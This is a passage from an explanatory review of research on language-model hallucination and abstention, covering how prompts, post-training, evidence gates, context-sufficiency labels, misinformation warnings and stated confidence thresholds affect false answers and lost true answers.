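Simhi and colleagues summarise these results as a range of 3% to 14% across all four settings, all three models and both sets of questions. The lowest rate is for Gemma on TriviaQA with realistic prompts, and the highest is for Llama on Natural Questions with the Alice-Bob story. Because the typing errors come with a story that lowers expectations, we can't tell from these rates what typing errors do on their own.

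Some correct answers became wrong even when the new prompt told the model to be truthful. Mistral at first correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but moved it to the Pacific after an instruction to stay grounded in facts. This doesn't show that asking for the truth causes errors, because the new prompts also had two fewer examples, which alone may have made some answers wrong. The experiment also starts from questions the model got right every time, so a new prompt could not increase the number of correct answers. And some "known" answers may have been guesses. A model that leans towards one of two or three oceans can repeat the same guess six times under one prompt, and a small change in wording can make it choose another.

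The errors depend heavily on the wording. Of the questions that a given model could otherwise answer but missed under at least one of two settings, it missed only 29–47% under both. Many errors under one prompt would therefore have been correct answers under another.

To check their labels, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it answers. Steering brings in no outside information, so it should help mainly where the model already holds the fact. On TriviaQA it corrected 13–21% of errors on known facts and 5–7% of errors on unknown ones. The labels therefore capture a real difference, although the models may have held some of the "unknown" facts after all, or steering may have produced some lucky guesses.

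The counts also give a rough estimate of how many errors rewording the prompt could fix. With the truthful prompts, Llama missed about 840 TriviaQA questions whose answers it knew, and it didn't know the answers to about 7,360 others. If it got all of those others wrong, only about a tenth of its errors concerned facts it had shown it could produce. On Natural Questions, the share was about 5%. These figures are probably too low, because exact matching rejects some correct answers and the test prompt may not have elicited every fact the model held. Even so, most errors in models of this size seem to come from missing knowledge. The share may be quite different in current models, which hold far more facts.

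### What a prompt can do about a missing fact

If the model lacks a fact, it appears that a prompt can only supply the fact, make a lucky guess more likely, or lead the model to abstain. An instruction to search the web is a way of supplying the fact, because the search results become part of the model's input.

This argument applies only to facts that the model can neither recall nor derive. A model that has never seen the product of 417 and 23, for example, may still be able to work it out. Splitting a question into smaller ones is one way to test whether the model can derive the answer. The argument also leaves out vaguer answers, which are neither lucky guesses nor abstentions, and which a prompt can lead a model with partial knowledge to give.

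The value of a hint depends on what else the model has learned. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Saskatchewan, and the model gives Regina (the correct answer) and Saskatoon equal probability. It will be right half the time. The user then adds that the capital is not the province's largest city. If the model has learned that Saskatoon is the largest, it can now rule Saskatoon out and answer "Regina" every time. Otherwise, the hint doesn't help it choose between the two cities.

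Someone also has to write the hint, and a person who knows enough to write a good one often already knows the answer. Gains in a test with hints may therefore not carry over to users who need the answer. If a second model writes the hint, the whole system may improve, but the added knowledge comes from the second model.

A prompt can also produce more lucky guesses by forbidding abstention. Suppose a model abstains on 100 questions and would have a 10% chance of guessing each correctly. If told to give its best guess, it would get about 10 right and 90 wrong. Accuracy over all questions would rise, which is why common scoring rules reward guessing.

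### Why missing facts produce false statements

A model that lacks a fact could in principle say so. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) explains why models often state a falsehood instead after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each document states at most one such fact. The chance that the next fact from the same source will be new is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data, a classic statistical result called the Good-Turing estimate. If half of the lunch reports in the training data appear only once, about half of future lunch reports will be new.

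Calibration here means that the probabilities a model gives to statements match, on average, how often such statements occur in real text. A calibrated model must therefore devote about half of its lunch reports to new ones. But it has no way to tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all the new reports it generates are false. For at least 99% of possible sets of training data,

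hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (T / F) − 7 / √n.

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, n. C measures miscalibration, T is the number of true facts, and F is the number of plausible falsehoods. This version of the bound also assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. If M is 0.5, C is 0.1, n is one million, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for each true fact, the hallucination rate is at least 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 39%.

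Kalai and Vempala stress that this bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time rarely hallucinates, but it is badly miscalibrated. Later training can also reduce hallucination while making the model somewhat less calibrated. The bound is low for facts that appear often in the training data, such as the titles of published books, so errors about those facts must have other causes.

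The bound applies to text generated without a prompt, so it sets no minimum error rate for answers to users' questions. In an appendix, Kalai and Vempala show that prompts can raise or lower the rate. If the prompts already contain all the facts, the model has no facts left to supply; in the extreme case, every prompt is a complete document and the model correctly adds nothing. But a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" has no factual completion, and a model that received only such prompts would hallucinate far more. The model could stop and admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and Vempala consider this unlikely when the training text contains no such retractions. Permission to abstain may help by making such an admission more likely.

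### Confident errors: the chat format or the training?

Most people use models after post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Alignment Paradox* that post-training makes confident errors much more common. They tested five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 closed-book questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Each pair was a base model, which had completed only the first stage of training, and its post-trained version. A wrong answer counted as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

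The prompts also differed. The base models received an instruction and two solved examples, while the post-trained models received the question in a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. Huang and colleagues therefore tested three model families in a third condition, giving the post-trained model a bare prompt without the template. The table gives the number of confident errors.

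| Model family | Base, few-shot prompt | Post-trained, bare prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that training accounts for most of the increase in confident errors, but the counts don't support this. In the Mistral family, training adds 801 errors and the template adds another 766. In the other two families, the template adds more errors than training does (529 against 90 for LLaMA, and 546 against 286 for Qwen). The ratios fit their conclusion better. For Qwen, training multiplies confident errors by 4.1 and the template by a further 2.4, while for LLaMA each multiplies them by about six.

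Neither calculation isolates the effect of training, because the first two columns use different prompts. The paper describes the prompts as identical, but its appendix shows that the bare prompt lacks the base prompt's instruction and solved examples. Isolating the effect would require giving the same prompt to both versions of a model, which none of the three conditions does.

A test of Tülu 3, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, gives better evidence because its developers released a version from each training stage. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences, and 852 after reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues used the same decoding protocol throughout, so the chat format probably does not explain the growth across the last three versions. However, confident correct answers also rose, from 6.5% of all questions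 to 24.6%. The share of confident answers that were wrong therefore grew much less than the number of errors, from about 4% to 13%.

The size of the overall effect is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors increase after post-training from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison, but from 92 to 924 in the test of prompt formats. The post-trained models are also less accurate than the base models in the main comparison, but more accurate in a breakdown by question set. All of these tables show more confident errors after post-training, and both the training and the prompt format seem to contribute.

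We can't tell from a model's high confidence whether it holds the fact. Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon, rather than Regina, as the capital of Saskatchewan with a probability of 0.99. When Huang and colleagues ranked all possible tokens by probability for confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 5 or 6. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, the median was 16 for Qwen and 42 for Mistral. This suggests that models hold many of the TriviaQA facts in some form and lack more of the PopQA ones. But a high rank is weak evidence that a model holds the fact, since any model that associates "Regina" with Canada could plausibly guess it.

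### Abstention and supplied facts in practice

A prompt that tells a model to abstain when unsure can work only if the model's confidence falls when it is wrong. Simhi and colleagues found that models were highly certain in 9–43% of their errors on facts they knew, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Prompting performed worst of the methods they compared for catching these errors.

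Huang and colleagues tested an instruction to reply "I do not know" unless completely confident. They applied it to equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers from four post-trained models.

| Model | Confident errors removed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 97.2% |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | 18.3% | 92.0% |
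| Qwen3-8B | 74.8% | 65.2% |

The same instruction had almost no effect on one model and a drastic effect on another. In nearly all the cases where it removed an error from Qwen's answers, Qwen abstained instead of giving the correct answer. The balanced test set also makes the instruction look more useful than it would be in ordinary use, where about 74% of Qwen's confident answers are right. Out of 1,000 confident answers in ordinary use, the instruction would remove about 196 errors and lose about 257 correct answers.

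Supplying the fact in the prompt worked better. Huang and colleagues took 1,404 of Mistral-7B's confident errors and added correct evidence to the prompt, either a Wikipedia passage or a statement from the database Wikidata. Of the 1,273 cases in their counts, 866 (68%) became correct and 407 (32%) stayed wrong. They attribute about 11 percentage points of the improvement to the change of format and the other 57 or so to the evidence. They believe the 407 answers stayed wrong because a false association in the model was strong enough to override the evidence, although some of the passages may not have stated the answer plainly.

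## Do instructions to abstain or to use only the supplied text remove true answers too?

Huang and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B suggests that an instruction to abstain when unsure can remove more true answers than errors. Every question in that test had an answer, and none came with a passage. In many applications, though, the model receives documents, and the developer wants it to decline when they lack the answer. Even when instructed to do so, the model may give unsupported answers, or it may withhold answers that the documents support.

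### One instruction, five kinds of evidence

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports a small test of both kinds of instruction. Its author, Angelina Hintsanen, wrote 50 factual questions by hand, ten for each of five conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | Response scored as right |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Text that contains the answer | The answer |
| Unanswerable | No text, or text without the answer | Abstention |
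| Conflicting evidence | Two sources that contradict each other | Abstention |
| Degraded retrieval | Text on the right topic that lacks the answer | Abstention |
| Adversarial pressure | An unanswerable question and a demand for a confident answer | Abstention |

Hintsanen tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, three OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. Each was tested in four set-ups: a plain prompt, a system prompt with an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, a gate that blocks some of the plain prompt's answers, and the instruction and gate together. The table gives the share of all 50 questions that ended in a hallucination. The last column gives the number of answerable questions each model got right, which was the same for all three.

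| Set-up | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 38% | 30% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Abstention instruction | 0% | 0% | 6% | 9 of 10 |
| Gate | 20% | 18% | 24% | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction and gate | 0% | 0% | 4% | 9 of 10 |

With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations fell from 19 to none, and one correct answer became an abstention. GPT-4o also abstained on one question it had answered correctly without the instruction. GPT-3.5-turbo replaced one correct answer with a wrong one, which may have been chance, since all the replies involved some randomness. GPT-4o-mini's one loss in ten is too little data to establish a rate of over-abstention, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

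More than half of GPT-4o-mini's improvement came from questions with conflicting sources. Under the plain prompt, it picked one side in all ten of those questions, but it already declined to answer nine of the ten simple unanswerable ones. Abstaining may not be the best response to a conflict. If one source dates an event to 1912 and another to 1921, reporting both dates tells the reader more than "ABSTAIN" does, and picking one will sometimes give the true date, but the scoring gives no credit for either response.

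The study counts any answer to the 40 questions outside the answerable group as a hallucination, even a true one. It also counts correct abstentions towards accuracy, so a program that wrote "ABSTAIN" for all 50 questions would score 80%. The three models scored 50–70% with the plain prompt, and GPT-4o-mini with the gate also scored 80%. Because abstaining is correct for four out of five questions, the test favours methods that abstain often. The lost answers would affect the results more if most questions were answerable.

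Hintsanen presents the study as a proof of concept and tested only one wording of the instruction. A milder wording might have kept the tenth answer, or it might have brought back some of the 19 errors.

### Why the gate misses conflicting sources

The gate calculates a support deficit S from three signals, each between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

- A is self-consistency. The software asks the question three times and takes the share of replies that agree with the majority.
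- P is paraphrase stability, the overlap in wording between the reply to the original question and the reply to a rephrased one.
- C is citation coverage, the share of the reply's content words that can be found in the supplied text. It is zero if there is no text.

The gate blocks an answer when S is above 0.55, meaning the three signals average less than 0.45. Suppose all three replies agree (A = 1), the rephrased question produces mostly the same words (P = 0.8), and nearly all of those words come from the passage (C = 0.9). S is then 0.1, so the user sees the answer.

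On the conflicting sources, the gate let seven of ten answers through for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The models consistently followed one source. Their answers had an A of at least 0.67 and a P of at least 0.46, and C was at least 0.26 because the chosen answer appeared in the text. Even an answer with all three minimum values would have an S of 0.54, just low enough to pass. None of the signals compares the sources with each other, so a model that always picks the same source looks like one that has found a well-supported answer. Hintsanen suggests a separate check for contradictions in the text.

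The instruction did much better on these questions, probably because the model reads both sources before answering or abstaining. Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both methods, but the 50 questions give little support for this. The instruction alone brought two of the models to zero hallucinations, and adding the gate removed one more error from the third. The combined set-up gives no answer if either the model abstains or the gate blocks the answer, so it also kept the instruction's over-abstention, and it needs about 22 model calls per question.

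### A test in which every answer counts as wrong

The case for the gate depends more on a second test. Hintsanen took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, supplied no text with them, and counted only abstention as correct.

| Set-up | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstention instruction | 0% | 0% | 38% |
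| Gate | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Instruction and gate | 2% | 0% | 0% |

These hallucination rates are the share of questions that the models answered. A true answer under the plain prompt still counted as a hallucination, and the models may have given many, since TruthfulQA questions have known answers. A reply of "I don't know" apparently counted as one too, because the software recognised an abstention only if the reply began with the word "abstain", which the plain prompt never told the models to use. The score of 100% was therefore almost guaranteed. Hintsanen states that the test measures whether a model abstains when told to, not whether its answers are true.

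Suppose that 60 of GPT-4o's 100 plain answers were true. The instruction would then have removed those 60 true answers along with the 40 false ones, leaving the user with no answers. This is a perfect result under the scoring rule. It would suit a company whose assistant must never answer without a document to cite, but would be a poor result for someone who just wants to know whether a popular belief is true.

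The gate's high blocking rate also has little to do with whether answers are true. When no text is supplied, C is zero, so A and P must add up to at least 1.35 for an answer to pass. P depends on shared words, so a true answer can fail if the model words it differently for the two versions of a question. The gate does block answers reliably, however. GPT-3.5-turbo did not follow the instruction on 38 questions, while the gate blocked its answers to all 100.

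### Questions that nobody could answer

The downside of abstaining is easier to judge on questions that nobody can answer well. Kirichenko and colleagues gathered more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones, and sorted them into six scenarios.

| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?" |
| False premise | "When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?" |
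| Stale | The current audience score of a television series' latest season |
| Subjective | "Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor?" |
| Underspecified context | "How many bolts in total does it take?", with the rest of the problem removed |
| Underspecified intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament, with no team named |

The 20 models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. With no special prompt, the best of them on average, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions that called for it, and GPT-4o on 69%. Results varied between datasets, from almost perfect on one set of unknowable facts to close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

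In two direct comparisons, further training an instruction-following model to write out long chains of reasoning before answering made it worse at abstaining.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

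Kirichenko and colleagues describe this as an average drop of 24%, but the figure is the mean of drops of 20 and 28 percentage points. In relative terms, the two models lost 30% and 39% of their correct abstentions. They suspect that the training rewards definite, confident answers. When s1.1 received only the question about the bolts, it inferred that the subject was the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. In another problem, s1.1 wrote several times in its reasoning that the length of a ladder was missing, tried a few lengths, and still chose one of the multiple-choice options. Expressions of doubt were more common in the reasoning than in the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer misses those that appear only in the reasoning.

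Some of the drop may come from the test format. After the reasoning, the researchers added the words "Final Answer" to make the model finish, which may have made it less likely to reply that the question has no answer. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, so reasoning training doesn't seem to reduce abstention by 20 points or more in every case.

### What a system prompt changed

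Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a long system prompt. In it, they told the model not to guess when there was too little evidence, to ask for clarification if a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption, and to choose among multiple-choice options only if the question gave enough information. They also told it that its knowledge ended in December 2023 and that it had no personal opinions.

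The prompt raised abstention recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision. By this measure, it removed few true answers.

But precision can hide some of that loss. Suppose a model rightly declines 300 unanswerable questions and needlessly declines 20 answerable ones. A new prompt raises these numbers to 450 and 30. Precision stays at about 94%, even though the model now declines 50% more answerable questions. The over-abstention rate would show this increase.

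The prompt's warnings about missing information, false assumptions, outdated knowledge and personal opinions also closely match scenarios in the benchmark. The researchers adapted it from a prompt by the team behind CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's 20 datasets. The result is useful to developers who know which unanswerable questions to expect, because they can write a similar prompt. It is weaker evidence about kinds of question that the prompt doesn't describe.

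Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful but think it is unlikely to fix the underlying problem, which they see as models' poor reasoning about uncertainty. Their results are consistent with this view but don't prove it. The ladder example suggests that a model can identify missing information and still fail to act on it, which an instruction might be enough to correct. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, the model invented the missing context, and a general rule about underspecified questions may not prevent that. It would help to test a prompt that names only some of the scenarios. If abstention also improved on the others, the model would be doing more than matching questions to a list.

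### When the passage does not contain the answer

An instruction to use only the supplied text tells the model to abstain whenever that text is not enough to answer the question. To measure how often models do so, researchers must know which passages are enough. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Judging this doesn't require knowing the true answer, so the test can also run while a system is in use.

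The definition requires more than relevance. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Similarly, a text that gives the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't establish where Bob was born unless it adds that all her children were born in a certain city.

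Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. The context was sufficient to answer 63 of the questions and insufficient for the other 52. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the labels 93% of the time. The next table shows how five models from 2024 answered the same questions.

| Model | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained |
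|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 17.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 3.2% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 1.6% |

The models gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of the questions whose context was insufficient. The study's standard prompts instructed models to answer "using only the provided search results", so this kind of instruction evidently does not stop a model from answering when the results are inadequate. The main prompt also required every reply to end with "The answer is:", which makes it hard for a model to decline. The study did not compare results with and without the restriction, so we can't tell how many errors it prevented.

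Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest error rate when the context was sufficient, but also the highest abstention rate, at 11.1%. It declined to answer seven questions that could be answered from the text. This caution may have prevented some errors, but it did not carry over to insufficient contexts, where Claude was wrong more often than three of the other models.

Supplying passages can itself make models more likely to answer. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text, even if unhelpful, may increase a model's confidence. Part of the fall is desirable, though, because many of the passages contained the answer.

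### The true answers that a strict rule would lose

Enforcing the instruction by blocking every answer whose context is insufficient would remove correct answers along with wrong ones. On larger sets of questions, the strongest models in the study correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context.

The size of the loss can be estimated for Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Joren and colleagues used 500 of these questions, and the context was insufficient for 277 (55.4%). Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 49.5% of those 277, or about 137, and 83.4% of the 223 with sufficient context, or about 186.

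| Context | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 223 | about 186 |
| Insufficient | 277 | about 137 |

Blocking all the answers in the second row would discard 137 of the 323 correct answers (42%). It would prevent at most 140 wrong answers, and probably fewer, because the model had already abstained on some of those questions. It would therefore lose about one correct answer for each error it prevented.

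A model can be right without sufficient text for several reasons. Some questions have only two possible answers, so guessing works half the time. Sometimes the model knew the answer from training. In other cases, the text supplies part of the answer and the model supplies the rest. For example, one question asks about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* and her role in the series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, which a model that knows the series can supply. A few cases are mistakes by the models that did the labelling or grading.

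Whether losing such answers matters depends on why the developer restricted the model to the text. Losing a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question matters little. An answer that combines the passage with something the model learned in training may be true and useful, but a reader can't confirm it from the passage alone. For a legal or medical archive, where every statement must be traceable, removing it might be correct. For general questions, removing it is over-abstention. Joren and colleagues prefer to combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, as they did for their accuracy curves, because using the label alone discards too many answers.

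### Faithful answers from a wrong source

A sufficient context can still be wrong, because the definition requires only a plausible answer. A passage that places the 2024 Olympics in Rome would count as sufficient, and a model that follows a context-only instruction perfectly would answer "Rome". Joren and colleagues deliberately let incorrect contexts count as sufficient because a system in use has no list of true answers to check against.

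Asking the model to begin with "According to the passage" changes what the reply asserts. If the passage wrongly says the Games were in Rome, the reply "According to the passage, the Games were in Rome" is still true, and it shows the reader where the claim came from. But a reader who trusts the passage will still be misled.

Readers usually do trust medical records. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a news release from February 2026, describes a study in which nine leading models received more than a million prompts containing false medical claims. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) explains that, for part of the study, the researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. One summary told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The models frequently repeated such advice when it appeared in a realistic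 note, so their replies were faithful to the note even though the advice was false.

In an earlier study, published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether a prompt can help. They wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test, and counted how often a model repeated the invented detail or elaborated on it. The models first received the cases without guidance, then with one added line warning that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*.

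Medical Economics (2025) reports that, without the warning, the six models adopted the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases. GPT-4o did best. Respan, a software vendor, counts 300 cases and reports averages for the six models. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues later repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025).

| Model | Without the mitigation prompt | With the mitigation prompt | Source |
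|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 65.9% | 44.2% | Respan |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | Medical Economics |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | Omar and colleagues |

The warning cut the average error rate by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half. In Mount Sinai's release, one of the senior researchers says it cut errors "nearly in half", which overstates the average reduction and understates GPT-4o's. If the average gives each model equal weight, the other five models' average rate fell from about 68% to about 48%, so they still adopted the false detail nearly half the time with the warning.

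GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o without a warning and much better with one. It could evidently recognise or question most of the invented details, but did not do so by default. The prompt seems to have brought out an ability the model already had, which is more than the warning given to the older models achieved. However, *New Model, Old Risks?* describes its addition only as a single mitigation prompt, and a difference in wording could account for part of the contrast.

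A model can stop elaborating on an invented syndrome by pointing out that no such syndrome exists, by ignoring the term and discussing the rest of the case, or by declining to answer. All three would lower the error rate, so a lower rate doesn't show which response the model gave. Only the first alerts a doctor to the mistake in the record, and the last also withholds any true advice the model could have given about the patient.

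A later study from the same institution suggests that short warnings also help on other clinical tasks. In *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that brief safety reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, 19 of which improved. The study measured how models responded to prepared clinical instructions and didn't repeat the test with invented details, so its rates are not comparable with those in the table.

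The warning about inaccurate information also conflicts with a context-only instruction, because it tells the model to doubt the only text it is allowed to use. A model that doubts too readily could lose true answers in another way, by rejecting details that are unusual but real, such as a rare disease or a new test. Every case in the 2025 study contained an invented term, so its rates don't measure how often this happens. Measuring it would require matching cases in which the unfamiliar term is real.

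## Do models follow a stated confidence threshold or penalty for errors?

An instruction to abstain "when uncertain" sets no threshold for uncertainty. A one-in-three chance of error may be acceptable when settling a bet about a film's release date, but not when checking a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a numerical confidence threshold for answering in the prompt, with a matching penalty for errors. If models followed the threshold, developers could adapt one prompt to each user's tolerance for mistakes by changing only the number. In most tests so far, changing the number has had little effect, although some large models respond to it and one recent training method makes smaller models respond much more.

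### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues base this proposal on their argument that most tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know" and even an unlikely guess may earn a point. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

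Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which can favour the model that guesses more. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, gives an example from the SimpleQA benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. When the prompt states how answers will be scored, GPT-5-mini is the more accurate of the two.

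The incentive to guess follows from simple arithmetic, but that arithmetic can't be used to estimate how much of models' guessing the incentive causes. Exams for people have the same problem. Some, such as India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers and stated the penalty in their instructions.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do the same, and to state the scoring rule in the prompt instead of applying it only when marking. Without a stated rule, a model that often abstains would do best under a high penalty for errors, and one that often guesses would do best under a low penalty. Stating the penalty would let the same model adjust, guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. Researchers could check whether a model does this by asking it the same questions at several stated confidence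 thresholds.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If a model's confidence (its estimated chance of being right) is c, its expected score from answering is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−L) = c(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays when c(1 + L) − L is at least zero, which means

c ≥ L / (1 + L).

| Penalty L | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score from answering at 90% confidence |
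|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −9.1 |

The penalty for a chosen threshold t is L = t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, this gives a penalty of 3, as in the *Nature* version, but the 2025 paper prints 2. The *Nature* version also describes an equivalent scheme in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns t, so abstaining earns 0.75 points at a 75% threshold.

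The rule can fail either because a model doesn't follow the threshold or because it applies the threshold to a bad estimate of its chance of being right. If a model estimates that chance at 99.5% when it is really 80%, answering follows the rule at L = 100 but loses an average of 19.2 points per question.

### Penalties up to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a method called RiskEval. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt gave the scoring rule, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and asked for either an answer with a numerical confidence or "ABSTAIN".

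The models answered almost every question at every penalty. Even on HLE, where most of them were usually wrong, they kept answering when the penalty for an error was 100 points. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same. This was appropriate, since a higher penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right, but it should have made the models decline to answer more often.

The wording may have contributed. The prompt told models to "provide your best answer", which sounds like a request to answer regardless. Wang and colleagues also tried telling models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This changed almost nothing, but the prompt still asked for a best answer, so the two instructions may have conflicted.

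In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) got a similar result with a prompt that asked models to maximise their expected score. They gave 11 models questions from GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a model that is right 90% of the time would score higher by never answering. Models built for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no advantage.

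Mohamadi and colleagues report that the models still answered even though they could follow the answer format, acknowledge the penalty and sometimes reason about their own uncertainty. This makes it unlikely that they answered because they misunderstood the instructions.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model states its confidence but doesn't act on it, a program can withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold. Wang and colleagues calculated how much this would help. They also measured policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model's decision to answer or abstain matches the one its stated confidence calls for. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence at a penalty of 100 should abstain, so answering counts as inconsistent.

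The table gives results for five of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + L, which puts different penalties on one scale. A model that always abstains scores 0, and one that answers every question wrong scores close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with an outside threshold |
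|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

A model can be highly consistent and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent of the ten models, mainly because its stated confidence was often close to certainty, and answering is consistent with that. But its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 73 percentage points on average, and it had the worst score of the ten with the outside threshold.

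The threshold improved every model's score on HLE, but none rose above zero. GPT-5-nano came closest, probably because its average confidence of 51% was so far below the required 91% or more that the program withheld nearly all its answers. On GPQA Diamond, which is easier, three models ended above zero, the best at 0.007. At these penalties, the outside threshold prevents large losses but lets through few useful answers.

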